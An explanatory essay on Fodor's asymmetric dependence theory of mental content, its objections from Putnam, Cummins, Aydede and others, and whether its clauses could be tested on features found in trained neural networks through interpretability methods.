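# Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory of content and whether it can be tested on trained neural networks

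## The problem of error in causal theories, and what a network feature is

The asymmetric dependence theory is an account of what makes a mental symbol mean one thing and not another. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor published a first version of it in 1987 and a fuller one in 1990. It is a causal theory, one of a family that starts from the idea that a mental symbol is about dogs because dogs cause it to occur. But other things also cause the symbol to occur, such as foxes in bad light. Fodor's answer was that foxes cause it only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still cause it if foxes stopped doing so. Fodor was writing about human minds, but trained neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, also contain internal states that particular inputs switch on. Researchers who study those states routinely give them names such as "dog", and Fodor set out to settle the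 kind of question this raises, which is whether the names are right.

The content of a representation is what it is about, and it determines when the representation is correct and when it is in error. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content, such as a pattern of firing in a brain. A tokening is one occurrence of a symbol, so a person who thinks of dogs twice tokens the symbol "dog" twice. A word in quotation marks names the vehicle, so "dog" refers to the item in the head rather than the animal.

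The verb "mean" covers two different relations. One is the relation in which smoke in a forest means fire and a child's spots mean measles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* follows standard usage in calling this natural meaning. It leaves no room for falsehood, because if there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. The other is the relation in which the sentence "Colleen has measles" means that Colleen has measles even when she does not, in which case the sentence is false. Thoughts can be false in the same way. So a causal theorist has to start from the sort of relation that holds between fire and smoke and explain how a thought can be false.

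Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, asked for conditions under which one thing represents another, stated without words like "means", "refers" or "intends", since using them would make the account circular. Causation looks like a good candidate because it is plainly part of the natural order and because it does better than the older idea that representations resemble what they represent. A photograph of one identical twin resembles both twins equally, but it is a picture of the one who stood in front of the camera.

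### The disjunction problem

In *Naturalizing Content*, Boghossian states the simplest form of the causal theory roughly this way: a symbol expresses a property if it is a law that things with that property cause tokenings of the symbol. Fodor called this sort of theory the crude causal theory.

If someone mistakes a fox for a dog at dusk, the natural description is that "dog" occurred, that "dog" means dog, and that the thought was false because the animal was a fox. The crude theory does not allow this description. Foxes at dusk cause tokenings of "dog" regularly enough for the connection to count as a law, so by the formula they are part of what the symbol means. On this theory, the symbol means *dog or fox-at-dusk*, and the thought was true. The same reasoning applies to any other mistake, because whatever causes a tokening becomes something the symbol correctly applies to. This is called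 the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the unwanted content.

Counting how often each animal causes the symbol makes the problem of error worse, even though dogs cause most of the tokenings. Suppose that 95 of every 100 tokenings follow dogs and 5 follow foxes. The symbol then occurs with dogs 95 times in 100, and with dogs-or-foxes 100 times in 100. If a symbol's content is whatever it correlates with best, as Fodor took causal theorists to assume, this symbol's content is dog-or-fox rather than dog or fox alone.

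Calling the route from foxes to "dog" unreliable does not solve the problem. The philosopher Robert Cummins, in the chapter *Covariance II*, points out that one can make any causal route reliable by specifying the circumstances in enough detail, such as the exact light, distance and angle. Some mistakes are also systematic. A person who always takes shrews for mice has a reliable connection from shrews to "mouse", but is wrong each time.

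A causal theory that explained only error would leave most of the problem unsolved, because in ordinary thought, things a symbol does not mean can trigger it without any mistake. A person asked what kind of animal Lassie was will think "dog" with no dog in sight. In Boghossian's example, a thought about platypuses leads to a thought about cows, and on the crude causal theory, "cow" would then mean *cow or platypus-thought*. Fodor uses "robustness" for the fact that a symbol keeps its meaning when things it does not mean trigger it. Tokenings of "cow" have all sorts of causes, Fodor wrote, and "they all mean *cow* for all of that".

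An electrode in the right place could presumably also set off the brain state that serves as "dog". A trigger that acts on the vehicle directly, bypassing its normal input, is called a wild cause. A real dog triggers the state through a chain of events that includes a pattern of light on the retina. The dog is the distal cause, out in the world, and the retinal pattern is a proximal cause, at the system's input. A causal theorist has to explain why the symbol means the dog and not the pattern.

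### Answers that Fodor rejected

Other philosophers had tried to separate the causes that fix content from other causes by describing a favoured situation in which only dogs would trigger "dog".

Dennis Stampe proposed that a symbol means whatever causes it under normal conditions, which would rule out dusk. Fodor objected that this does not settle what the symbol means under abnormal conditions. Stampe's example was a tree stump, whose rings represent the tree's age. Suppose that wood-boring insects produced some of the rings. Fodor argued that even if rings represent age when a tree grows normally, it does not follow that these rings misrepresent its age, because they could correctly represent the insects' work. By the same reasoning, "dog" could mean *dog* at noon and *dog or fox* at dusk, so calling a fox "dog" at dusk would not be an error.

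A second group, which includes Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, appeals to evolved functions. On their view, the mental state "dog" means dog if natural selection favoured it for responding to dogs. Fodor was inclined towards natural functions in 1984 but later turned against them, arguing that selection cannot distinguish between descriptions that fit the same cases. For example, suppose a rabbit freezes when a certain neuron fires, and everything in its surroundings that looks like a dog is a dog. Selection for detecting dogs is then no different from selection for detecting dog-look-alikes, so it doesn't determine which of the two the neuron represents. In *Darwin and Disjunction*, Lawrence Shapiro replies that a state counts as the solution to a selection problem only under particular descriptions, and that branches of evolutionary theory such as foraging theory depend on choosing the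 right one.

Fred Dretske tried to explain error through learning instead. During a training period, a teacher makes sure that only dogs elicit "dog"; after that the content is fixed, and later responses to foxes are errors. Fodor doubted that learning ever stops so cleanly. The main objection, though, is that if a fox at dusk triggers "dog" after training, it would presumably have done so during training too, had one turned up. So training connected "dog" with dogs-or-foxes all along. Dretske could hardly dismiss foxes that never appeared, because on his account causes that never operated can still count towards content. One could reply that the teacher would have corrected the response to the fox, but then the content depends on the teacher's intentions, which a theory of content also has to explain.

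That last exchange matters more for neural networks than it did in 1984, because everything a network does results from training, which has a built-in signal for correction. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) illustrate the disjunction problem with a neural state in a frog that both flies and bees cause. They report that most naturalistic theories still answer the problem by appealing to function, including functions acquired through learning.

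Fodor came to think that no favoured situation would leave dogs as the only trigger of "dog", because thoughts cause other thoughts even in good light, in healthy brains and long after the symbol has been learned. He instead allowed "dog" any number of triggers and asked how they are related. A link, here, is a lawlike connection between a property and the tokening of a symbol. The fox link depends on the dog link, because foxes trigger "dog" when people mistake them for dogs, and if dogs did not trigger it, foxes would not either. The dog link does not depend on the fox link, since a person could learn to tell foxes apart and still recognise dogs. This one-way dependence picks out dogs as the content of "dog".

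### Features of trained networks

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes a number on. Training adjusts the weights over millions or billions of examples until the network does its task well. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next piece of a text. (Engineers call these pieces tokens, a usage unrelated to tokenings.) The numbers that a layer's neurons put out for a given input form a list called the activation vector, which gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron.

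Researchers use "feature" for the meaningful parts of a network's activity, but Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that they use the word in two senses. A feature is sometimes a component of the network, such as a neuron, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The first sense refers to the vehicle of a representation and the second to its content. Only the first suits a causal theory, because a causal theorist wants to know what makes the internal item occur and cannot start by assuming what it is about. In this sense, a feature is an internal unit or direction that researchers treat as carrying one piece of information, and it is tokened whenever it is active.

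Single neurons are the obvious candidates for vehicles, and early work on image classifiers seemed to find neurons for *red* or for *vertical edge*. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions one in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

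A polysemantic neuron raises the disjunction problem in practice. In the case of "dog" and the fox, everyone knows the right answer beforehand, and the theory only has to produce it. Nobody knows the right answer for the neuron. It might mean *cat face*, in which case its responses to cars are errors. It might mean *cat face or car front*, in which case it is right about both, or it might have no single content at all. Bricken and colleagues do not use Fodor's terms, but those terms at least make clear what would settle the question. If car fronts activated the neuron only because cat faces did, the activations on car fronts would be errors. If each link would survive the loss of the other, neither trigger would be a better candidate for the neuron's content. A list of the inputs that activate the neuron can't distinguish these two cases, because it would be the same in both.

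There is some reason to expect real disjunctions in trained networks. Bricken and colleagues work through a toy case with one neuron, which can only be on or off, and four equally frequent kinds of input, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct prediction. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts perfectly on A but can only split its probability evenly among three options the rest of the time. Its average error (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer) is then ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two options, and the average error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to both, and in this toy case its link to B does not depend on its link to A.

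A different source of polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A feature is then a direction in the space of activations, and a single neuron takes part in many of them. To find the directions, Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that decomposes a model's activations into many rarely active features. It approximates each activation vector **x** as

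**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁(**x**)**d**₁ + *f*₂(**x**)**d**₂ + …

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is a direction and each *f* is a number, zero or positive, giving how active that feature is. Training penalises two things, the gap between the sum and the original vector and the total amount of activity among the features, so that only a few features are active for any one input. The model in this experiment was tiny, a single layer with 512 neurons. From 8 billion samples of its activations the researchers learned sets of between 512 and 131,072 features, and studied one set of 4,096 in detail.

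Many of these features look much cleaner than neurons. The method does not solve the disjunction problem, though, because the number of features it finds and how finely they divide things up depend on settings the experimenter picks. A feature in a small set can split into several in a larger one. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled basis for preferring one decomposition to another, and they doubt that there must be a single true one.

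Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the inputs on which it is most active and having a person or another language model write a short description of what those inputs have in common. They can then check the description by using it to predict when the feature will be active on new text. This procedure is close to the crude causal theory, since it takes a feature's content to be whatever its triggers share, and it has the same weakness. If a feature is active on many passages about dogs and a few about foxes, the person writing the label has to decide whether the foxes are part of the meaning or are noise, and the activations alone don't settle which. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, class such labels as evidence of association only. A good label separates the contexts in which a feature is active from those in which it is not, but it does not confirm what the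 feature does in the network. They cite work in which labels scored well even on random structure.

Researchers also use probes, ablation and steering. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the network's activations to identify a property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In ablation, researchers remove or zero a component to see what changes. In steering, they set a feature's activation by hand and observe the output. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but Joshi and colleagues insist that this does not show that the network uses it. Ablation and steering can show use, but they ordinarily test the effects of a feature being active or inactive. Fodor's theory is about what causes the feature to be active, and which of those causes would still activate it if others no longer did.

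A language model trained only on text has no direct contact with dogs, but people wrote some of that text because of dogs. Millière and Buckner think this indirect causal connection to the world is arguably real. Applying Fodor's theory to such a model raises two questions. The first is whether training on text creates the lawlike links that the theory needs, or only registers which words tend to occur together. The second is whether, if the links exist, an experiment on the network could show which of them depend on which.

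## Fodor's theory stated clause by clause

Fodor's fullest statement of the theory is in "A Theory of Content, II", an essay in his 1990 book *A Theory of Content*. Cohen, in *Information and Content*, gives it as three clauses. A symbol S means X if:

1. "Xs cause Ss" is a law.
2. Xs actually cause some Ss.
3. For every property Y other than X, if Ys actually cause Ss as Ys, then the link from Ys to S depends asymmetrically on the link from Xs to S.

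The three clauses are the law clause, the actual-causation clause and the dependence clause. X and Y stand for properties, such as being a cow, and S stands for a symbol in the head, such as "cow". None of the clauses uses a word like "means" or "refers", so the account meets the condition Fodor set in 1984.

A pair of conditionals defines asymmetric dependence. Write X → S for the law that Xs cause Ss, and Y → S for the law that Ys do. Then Y → S depends asymmetrically on X → S when both of these are true:

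(a) If X → S did not hold, Y → S would not hold either.

(b) If Y → S did not hold, X → S would still hold.

Logicians write "not" as ¬ and "if it were the case that ..., it would be the case that ..." as □→, which gives:

(a) ¬(X → S) □→ ¬(Y → S)

(b) ¬(Y → S) □→ (X → S)

Conditional (a) makes the relation a dependence, and (b) makes it one-way. Both are about situations that are not actual. Philosophers usually judge such a claim by imagining a situation in which the "if" part is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one, then asking whether the "then" part is true there. They call these situations possible worlds, and describe them as nearer or more distant.

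### A horse taken for a cow

Suppose a woman looks over a gate at night, sees a horse and thinks "cow". It is a law that cows trigger "cow" in her, and some have done so in the past, so the property of being a cow satisfies the law clause and the actual-causation clause. Horses in the dark trigger the symbol too. If the look of a cow no longer made her think "cow", a horse that looked like a cow wouldn't either, so (a) is true. If she brought a torch, horses would stop triggering the symbol but cows would still trigger it, so (b) is also true. "Cow" therefore means cow, and her thought about the horse was false. Cummins objects in *Covariance II* that this sort of reasoning breaks the two links at different points, the cow link in her mind and the horse link in how the animal looks.

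The property of being *a cow or a horse* is a more awkward rival, because every animal in the example has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whose own example uses dogs and foxes, handles it as follows. If the cow link breaks, the horse link breaks too, so nothing remains of the link from cows-or-horses to "cow". But the cow link can survive the loss of the disjunctive link, since cows alone might be enough to trigger the symbol. The disjunctive link therefore depends on the cow link, but not the reverse. (According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor's own explanations of 1987 and 1990 differ from this one and from each other.) The claim that the cow link can survive alone is open to question. As long as cows trigger the symbol, some things that are cows-or-horses trigger it, so the claim holds only if the disjunctive law requires horses to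 trigger it as well.

The theory allows some disjunctive meanings. On Cummins's reading, a symbol means *A or B* if both As and Bs are linked to it and neither link depends asymmetrically on the other.

### Laws and properties

Fodor's laws hold only other things being equal, so they describe what a cow would make someone think in suitable conditions. Actual cows often fail to make anyone think "cow", because they are in a dark barn or in front of someone distracted, and most never meet the thinker. Cohen explains that such failures do not count against the laws.

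Cohen doubts that anyone can say what the suitable conditions are without mentioning what the symbol means. Someone must be looking through a microscope for a paramecium, a single-celled organism, to trigger "paramecium", but looking through a microscope prevents an aardvark from triggering "aardvark". The conditions also depend on what the person believes, since a man who thinks that aardvarks are invisible to the naked eye will not think "aardvark" when one walks past. If the list of conditions has to mention meanings and beliefs, the theory assumes what it was supposed to explain.

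Fodor had considered a version of this worry in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*. Nobody sees protons, so the connection between a proton and the thought "proton" depends on instruments and on much of what the thinker believes about physics. Fodor answered, in a passage Cummins quotes at length, that the theory needs only a reliable connection between protons and "proton", and that it can state that this connection exists without describing the beliefs that sustain it. Cummins objected that if the connection works by inference from stored knowledge, then mental representation explains the connection, so the connection cannot also explain mental representation. Fodor's answer does avoid semantic and intentional terms, but it is much less clear that it avoids this circularity.

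The words "as Ys" in the dependence clause (philosophers often write "*qua* Ys") limit the clause to properties that are responsible for the effect. A cow that triggers "cow" is also a brown thing, an animal and perhaps somebody's property. Brown things therefore often cause tokenings of "cow", but not because they are brown. The restriction also explains Fodor's verdict on frogs, which snap at any small dark thing that moves. He concluded that flies trigger the frog's internal state as small dark things, so the state means *little black dot* and the frog has no fly detector.

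Because the clauses relate properties, they can distinguish properties that always occur together. Cohen's example is being an aardvark and being a nocturnal, burrowing African mammal that eats termites. Even if a law of nature guaranteed that the same animals had both properties, Fodor could say that the second triggers "aardvark" only because the first does. But the method fails when two properties could not possibly occur separately. An example that goes back to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine is being an aardvark and being undetached parts of an aardvark. No possible situation contains one without the other, so there is none in which one link is broken and the other kept.

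### Dependence at one time

Pavlov's dogs show why Fodor needed a further restriction. A dog salivates at food, and if a bell rings before every meal, it comes to salivate at the bell too. It does so only because it first salivated at food, and it would have salivated at food even if there had never been a bell. Over the dog's lifetime, the link between bell and salivation therefore depends asymmetrically on the link between food and salivation. This suggests that salivation means *food*, even though salivation is not a thought and a dog that salivates at a bell has not believed anything false.

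Fodor replied that the dependence must be synchronic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's formulation, breaking the X link at a given moment would break the Y links at that same moment. In a trained dog, the bell presumably triggers salivation independently of the food link. If food stopped making the dog salivate, the bell would still do so for at least a while, so the bell link no longer depends on the food link. This is an empirical assumption about dogs. If the bell works by making the dog expect food, the two links may be too closely tied for Fodor's reply to work.

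In a second case, reading the dependence historically gives a real concept the wrong content. A child learns "aardvark" entirely from pictures. Real aardvarks would not trigger the symbol in her if pictures had not done so first, so on this reading the symbol would mean *aardvark picture*. Fodor held that once she has the concept, the dependence runs the other way, and pictures trigger "aardvark" only because aardvarks would. That is plausible if the child takes the pictures to be pictures of an animal, but if she could not tell a picture from an animal, it is hard to see why the dependence between the two links should run in only one direction.

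Cummins calls the synchronic restriction "rather ad hoc", but it has a rationale, since two people who would now use a symbol in exactly the same way seem to mean the same thing by it, however they learned it. The restriction matters for neural networks because, on Fodor's reading, a feature's historical dependence on the training data does not determine what the feature means.

### Actual causes and Twin Earth

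The actual-causation clause adds little for cows, but a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam makes its purpose clear. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that its rivers and seas contain XYZ, a substance that looks and tastes like water but is not H₂O. An Englishman in 1700 would think "water" if shown a glass of XYZ, so the link from XYZ to his symbol looks as lawlike as the link from H₂O. He could not tell the two apart, so neither link seems to depend asymmetrically on the other. Most philosophers nevertheless hold that his thoughts are about H₂O and that he would be wrong to call XYZ water.

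The 1990 clauses are meant to give this result. No XYZ has ever triggered a thought on Earth, so XYZ fails the actual-causation clause and cannot be what "water" means. The dependence clause covers only things that actually cause the symbol, so the XYZ link does not have to depend on anything. In *Keep Making Sense*, Segal calls the addition ad hoc and thinks Fodor made it mainly to get Twin Earth right.

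The actual-causation clause creates a problem for "unicorn", because no unicorn has ever caused anyone to think "unicorn". A theory based only on what would happen avoids this problem, since unicorns would trigger the symbol if there were any. With the clause in place, the theory does not give "unicorn" its meaning directly. Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, reports that Fodor was considering a different treatment at the time, on which "unicorn" is a complex symbol built out of simpler ones. A related difficulty arises for the child with the picture book. If she has never met an aardvark, then aardvarks have caused her thoughts only in the sense that one once stood in front of a photographer or an illustrator. The clause leaves open how long a causal chain may be, and whether a language model that has learned about dogs from people's writing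 satisfies the clause depends on that length.

In the same essay, Aydede discusses another answer to Twin Earth that does not rely on actual causes. Fodor wrote that people have a settled policy of using "water" only for stuff of the same kind as the local samples. They would therefore apply it to XYZ only by mistaking XYZ for H₂O, which makes the XYZ link depend on the H₂O link. But a policy is an intention, and a theory of content cannot assume intentions. In a footnote, Fodor replaced the policy with a fact about what the symbol tracks in worlds where the thinker can tell the two substances apart. Aydede replies that a thinker in one of those worlds has learned some chemistry, which has changed how he is disposed to use the symbol. The synchronic reading concerns the thinker's present dispositions, and at present he is disposed to apply the symbol to both substances. Aydede concludes that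 "water" meant *H₂O or XYZ* until people could tell the difference, and is inclined to accept the result. The argument is strong because it relies only on Fodor's own restriction to present dispositions.

In place of Cohen's actual-causation clause, Aydede's version requires that things other than Xs also actually trigger the symbol. This requirement builds robustness into the theory, and Fodor needed it because of causal chains. Lightning causes smoke by causing fire, so the link from lightning to smoke depends asymmetrically on the link from fire to smoke. But this dependence does not make smoke mean *fire* in the sense that allows for falsehood, because fire also causes all the smoke that lightning causes in this way. A symbol with robust meaning must sometimes occur when the thing it means played no part in causing it.

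### How much the theory claims

A person can token "aardvark" to classify something, as in "that is an aardvark", or while thinking, for example, that an aardvark is a beautiful animal. Cohen notes that in another 1990 essay, "Information and Representation", Fodor limited the theory to the first use, which he called labelling. The reason for the limit is that someone musing about aardvarks is not claiming that whatever prompted the thought was one. The limit seems less necessary in the three-clause version, because the dependence clause covers tokens caused by thoughts and questions as well as those caused by foxes and horses. On this view, a question about Lassie triggers "dog" only because dogs do.

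Fodor also claimed to have given only a sufficient condition. A symbol that satisfies all the clauses means X, but one that fails a clause might still mean X. He thought it was enough to show how a symbol could have content in a purely physical world, without showing that human symbols get theirs this way. His reason, which Segal quotes from *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), was that psychologists are entitled to assume that people have beliefs and desires only if they can give sufficient conditions for them in naturalistic terms, or at least see no reason in principle why such conditions couldn't be given.

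This makes the theory hard to refute. A critic has to find something that satisfies every clause but means something else, or means nothing. Showing that the symbol "cow" in actual people fails one of the clauses is not enough. *"X" means X* (Adams and Aizawa, 1992) argues that the 1990 conditions are both too weak and too strong. Fodor has to answer the first charge, because conditions that are too weak assign content where there is none. He could concede the second, that the conditions exclude symbols that do have content, but his theory would then leave unexplained why those symbols mean what they do.

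### From 1987 to 1994

Segal states the version in *Psychosemantics* as three conditions for a symbol to mean A without being true of Bs: As cause the symbol; in nearby worlds where As do not cause it, Bs do not either; and in nearby worlds where Bs do not cause it, As still do. The second and third conditions restate conditionals (a) and (b) in terms of possible worlds. The conditions do not require that any A has ever actually caused the symbol. Fodor did not yet need that requirement to handle Twin Earth, because he then held that thoughts have a second, narrow kind of content. He defined narrow content as a mapping from environments to ordinary contents. People on Earth and Twin Earth share the whole mapping, which gives H₂O for Earth and XYZ for Twin Earth.

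By 1990 Fodor was stating the theory as a relation between laws and had added the actual-causation clause. Adams and Aizawa trace his changes to problems that critics had found in the earlier list. According to Cohen, Fodor sometimes treats asymmetric dependence in the 1990 essay as metaphysically basic, meaning that one law simply depends on another and this dependence does not consist in the truth of the conditionals. That would affect how the theory could be tested, because (a) and (b) would still be evidence of dependence, but a false conditional would no longer prove that the dependence was missing. Cohen remarks that this makes alleged counterexamples even harder to assess. Fodor seems to have kept some sympathy for the idea, since he told Aydede in correspondence that it was a mistake to explain laws in terms of counterfactuals.

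*The Elm and the Expert* attempts to "reconcile the computational model of human cognition with information-theoretic semantics", according to *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton, 1997). In his book, Fodor gave up both narrow content and the appeal to actual history. He argued that Twin Earth was no longer a problem because the laws of nature do not allow a substance that is just like water but is not H₂O. Lookalikes do exist, such as the two minerals called jade, but he thought that psychology could treat them as accidents.

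His main example against making content depend on history was Swampman, the philosopher Donald Davidson's imaginary creature that comes into existence by chance as an exact physical replica of Davidson. No water has ever caused anything in Swampman's head, but Fodor held that it thinks that water is wet, because "it's the counterfactuals that count for content". A Swampman that appeared on Twin Earth would be thinking about XYZ, since XYZ is what would trigger its symbol in the worlds nearest to that planet. Segal finds this odd, because one could just as well ask what would trigger the symbol if the creature encountered the substance, and then H₂O would do as well as XYZ. He prefers that question because it lets psychologists make the same generalisations about both creatures, but he allows that Fodor may choose which counterfactuals his theory uses.

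Fodor made two other additions in 1994. Breaking links doesn't help with undetached aardvark parts, so he proposed looking at the inferences that a thinker makes with the symbol. This moves him some way from a theory on which only links to the world determine content. The other addition concerns words like "elm" and "beech", which many people use without being able to tell the trees apart. Fodor suggested that deferring to experts could sustain the link between elms and a layman's "elm". Aydede thinks this extension is untenable but doesn't argue the point. If it works, part of what connects a symbol with the world can be in other people's heads, and a language model's connection with dogs would have to be largely of that kind.

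### What the clauses would require of a network feature

Suppose researchers find a feature in a language model and name it "dog". To apply the 1990 theory to it, they would first have to decide how active the feature must be to count as tokened, because Fodor's symbols either occur or do not, while a feature can be active to any degree. They would then need to establish the following.

| Part of the theory | What it requires of the "dog" feature |
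|---|---|
| Law | Dogs, by way of what people write about them, would activate the feature in new cases as well as in the texts that the researchers happened to collect. |
| Other things being equal | The researchers can say which failures to activate do not count, and can do so without assuming that the feature means *dog*. |
| Actual causation | Real dogs lie somewhere in the causal history of some activations. This clause is absent from the 1987 version, and Fodor gave up the appeal to history in 1994. |
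| "As Ys" | For each other trigger, the researchers know which property of the text is responsible. A passage about foxes might activate the feature because of the foxes, or because it also mentions a kennel. |
| Dependence, conditional (a) | If dogs no longer activated the feature, foxes, kennels and every other trigger would no longer activate it either. |
| Dependence, conditional (b) | If foxes no longer activated the feature, dogs still would, and the same goes for each of the other triggers. |
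| Synchronic reading | Both conditionals are true of the trained network as it stands, whatever order it learned things in. |
| Robustness | Something other than dogs does sometimes activate the feature. A perfectly clean feature, which responded to dogs and nothing else, would not qualify. |
| Labelling | Some activations classify what a text is about. Fodor's distinction has no obvious counterpart in a system whose basic task is to predict the next piece of text. |
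| Sufficiency | A feature that meets all the conditions means *dog*. One that fails a condition may still mean *dog* for some other reason. |

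## Objections from thought experiments, and the choice of counterfactual

In conditionals (a) and (b), a link has failed, so that either cows or horses no longer trigger "cow". Neither conditional specifies how the link failed, and whether it is true can depend on that. Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, raised this objection to Fodor's theory using a series of ordinary words. It is the objection that matters most for an experiment, because an experimenter has to break the link in some particular way.

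### How a link fails

Putnam's examples are English words, but his argument also applies to mental symbols. Fodor's theory requires that if cats did not trigger "cat", pictures of cats would not trigger it either. Putnam accepts this, because the word would then probably mean something else, and there would be no reason for pictures of cats to trigger it.

The other direction is less secure. Suppose that pictures of cats did not trigger "cat". A natural explanation would be that most people had no idea what cats look like, but then cats would not trigger the word either. Each link would depend on the other, and there would be no asymmetry. Fodor could insist that in the nearest such worlds people are blind or cannot recognise things in pictures, but Putnam finds this implausible. He suggests that Fodor would do better to read the law as claiming only that cats *sometimes* trigger "cat". Even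 if ordinary people did not know what cats look like, a few biologists would, so cats would still sometimes trigger the word. Fodor could exclude apples, which might make someone say "cat" on some odd occasion, by answering that no law connects them with the word. Putnam grants him this notion of a law for the sake of argument.

Pretend soldiers are a harder case for the theory. Both soldiers and people pretending to be soldiers trigger the word "soldier". For the word to mean soldier, real soldiers must still trigger it if pretenders stop doing so. But as long as "soldier" keeps its meaning, people who claim to be soldiers will trigger it. If they stopped triggering it, the most likely reason would be that the word had changed its meaning, and then real soldiers would not trigger it either. Fodor could get the result he wants by specifying that people have become infallible at spotting pretenders.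 Putnam replies that a world with such people is extremely far from the actual one, and that they could not have the knowledge they would need without already having a language.

Putnam would answer the question of what would happen if cats didn't cause "cat" by asking, "What situation do you have in mind?" Someone might say it is one in which the word refers to a different animal, but Fodor cannot, because he is trying to define reference. Putnam thinks that judging even an everyday counterfactual involves judging the speaker's intentions, which Fodor may not use either. If a woman says that a lump of sugar would have dissolved in her coffee, her listeners ignore the physically possible situations in which the sugar goes in and stays whole, because these are too far-fetched to be relevant to what she meant.

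The obvious reply is that geologists use counterfactuals too, and geology is not about minds. Putnam answers that human interests also enter into geology. Fodor doesn't need to win that general dispute, but he has a more specific problem. A geologist who claims that a valley would be shallower without the last ice age can describe that situation in terms of ice and rock. Fodor has not given a description of that kind for "if cows did not trigger 'cow'".

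The theory may escape this objection if dependence between laws is treated as basic, as Fodor sometimes treated it. *Naturalizing Meaning* (Rønning 2008) quotes a 1990 passage in which Fodor says that one can know that a law connects two properties without having much idea which counterfactuals are true because of it. But an experimenter can only change something and see what happens. Fodor also kept using counterfactuals, as Boghossian points out, for lack of anything better.

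Cummins made the ambiguity precise by objecting that Fodor breaks the two links at different points. In *Covariance II*, mice and shrews both trigger "mouse" through the same mousey look. Each route therefore has its own first stage, from the animal to the look, and both share a second stage, from the look to the symbol. Fodor gets the right answer if the mouse link breaks at the shared stage and the shrew link breaks at its own first stage, perhaps because the thinker has learned to tell the animals apart. Cummins admitted that he had no conclusive argument against using a different rule for each conditional, but he found it hard to believe that "mouse" means mouse *because* of two conditionals evaluated this way.

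Cummins also doubts that people who learn about shrews must become able to tell them from mice. They might only become unsure whenever they saw either animal, as doctors can understand the difference between two diseases and still confuse them in patients. In that case, anything that broke the link between shrews and "mouse" would also break the link between mice and "mouse".

### Whether meaning explains the dependence

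If the dependences do hold, something presumably explains why. A tokening of "dog" in the brain is a neurochemical event, and one would expect many things to be able to cause such an event independently of one another. It is then unclear why foxes should be able to cause it only because dogs can. Fodor cannot answer that "dog" means dog and that people associate foxes with dogs, because he needs the dependence to explain the meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this objection and credits versions of it to Seager, Adams and Aizawa, Wallis, and Gibson.

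Perceptual mistakes can be explained without mentioning meaning. Shrews trigger "mouse" because they look like mice and some machinery in the brain responds to that look, so the shrew link would fail if the machinery did. This does not explain why the shrew link depends on the mouse link and not the reverse, because mice trigger the symbol through the same machinery. Cummins describes the shrews as "poaching" on the route from mice to the symbol, and to call this poaching is already to assume that the route belongs to the mice.

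Thoughts that trigger other thoughts are harder to explain without appealing to meaning. A question about Lassie makes people think "dog" because they understand the question, so the causal route to "dog" depends on the meanings of other symbols. Fodor's reply about protons would keep semantic words out of his definition, but it would not show that dependence is more basic than meaning. Cummins suspects that Fodor has the order of explanation backwards. On Cummins's view, a shrew that triggers "mouse" causes an error because "mouse" means mouse, and this might still be an error if the shrew link and the mouse link each depended on the other.

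Cummins supports this with a story about a tribe that needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that the children practise catching shrews. A child named Broomhilda has never seen a mouse and would not recognise one, but she knows that mice work in the potion and shrews do not. Her symbol's link to shrews depends on its link to mice, because nobody would have trained her on shrews without the aim of catching mice. The link to mice also depends on the link to shrews, since she would not have it without the shrews. By Fodor's clauses, her symbol should therefore mean *mouse or shrew*, but Cummins thinks it plainly means *mouse*.

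Fodor replies with the synchronic restriction, under which only Broomhilda's present dispositions count, however she acquired them. This makes her training irrelevant, but it isn't clear that it makes her symbol mean *mouse*, because she would respond to the two animals alike if she met them. The reason to favour mice is her belief that only a mouse will do, and that belief itself has content.

*Robustness without asymmetry* (Manfredi and Summerfield, 1992) attacks Fodor's 1990 theory on the grounds that a symbol can keep its meaning when other things trigger it, even if their links to the symbol do not depend asymmetrically on the link from the thing it means. A case that does not depend on history is easy to construct. Suppose that every cow in the world turned blue and lost its horns overnight. The next morning, a farmer who saw a cow would not think "cow", but a brown horse in poor light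 could still make him think it. "Cow" would surely still mean cow, yet the horse link would have outlasted the cow link. Fodor's best reply is that the farmer has other ways of recognising cows, such as their smell and the news on the radio, so the cow link has not really failed. This reply works better for farmers than for a system that recognises cows by a single cue.

Manfredi and Summerfield also argue that "the disjunction problem" refers to several related problems, and that nobody should assume they have a single solution. That caution applies to a network feature named "dog". Foxes might activate it through the same cues as dogs, and the word "kennel" through a learned association. Breaking the dog link could then remove one response and leave the other.

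Putnam raises a difficulty about causes shared by almost all tokenings of a word. English speakers say "cat" partly because earlier English speakers did. Without that earlier behaviour, "cat" would not be a word, and cats would not trigger it. But if cats did not trigger it, the word would have some other meaning, and the earlier behaviour would still contribute to its use. The link between cats and "cat" therefore depends asymmetrically on the behaviour of earlier speakers, so by Fodor's test "cat" should refer to that behaviour.

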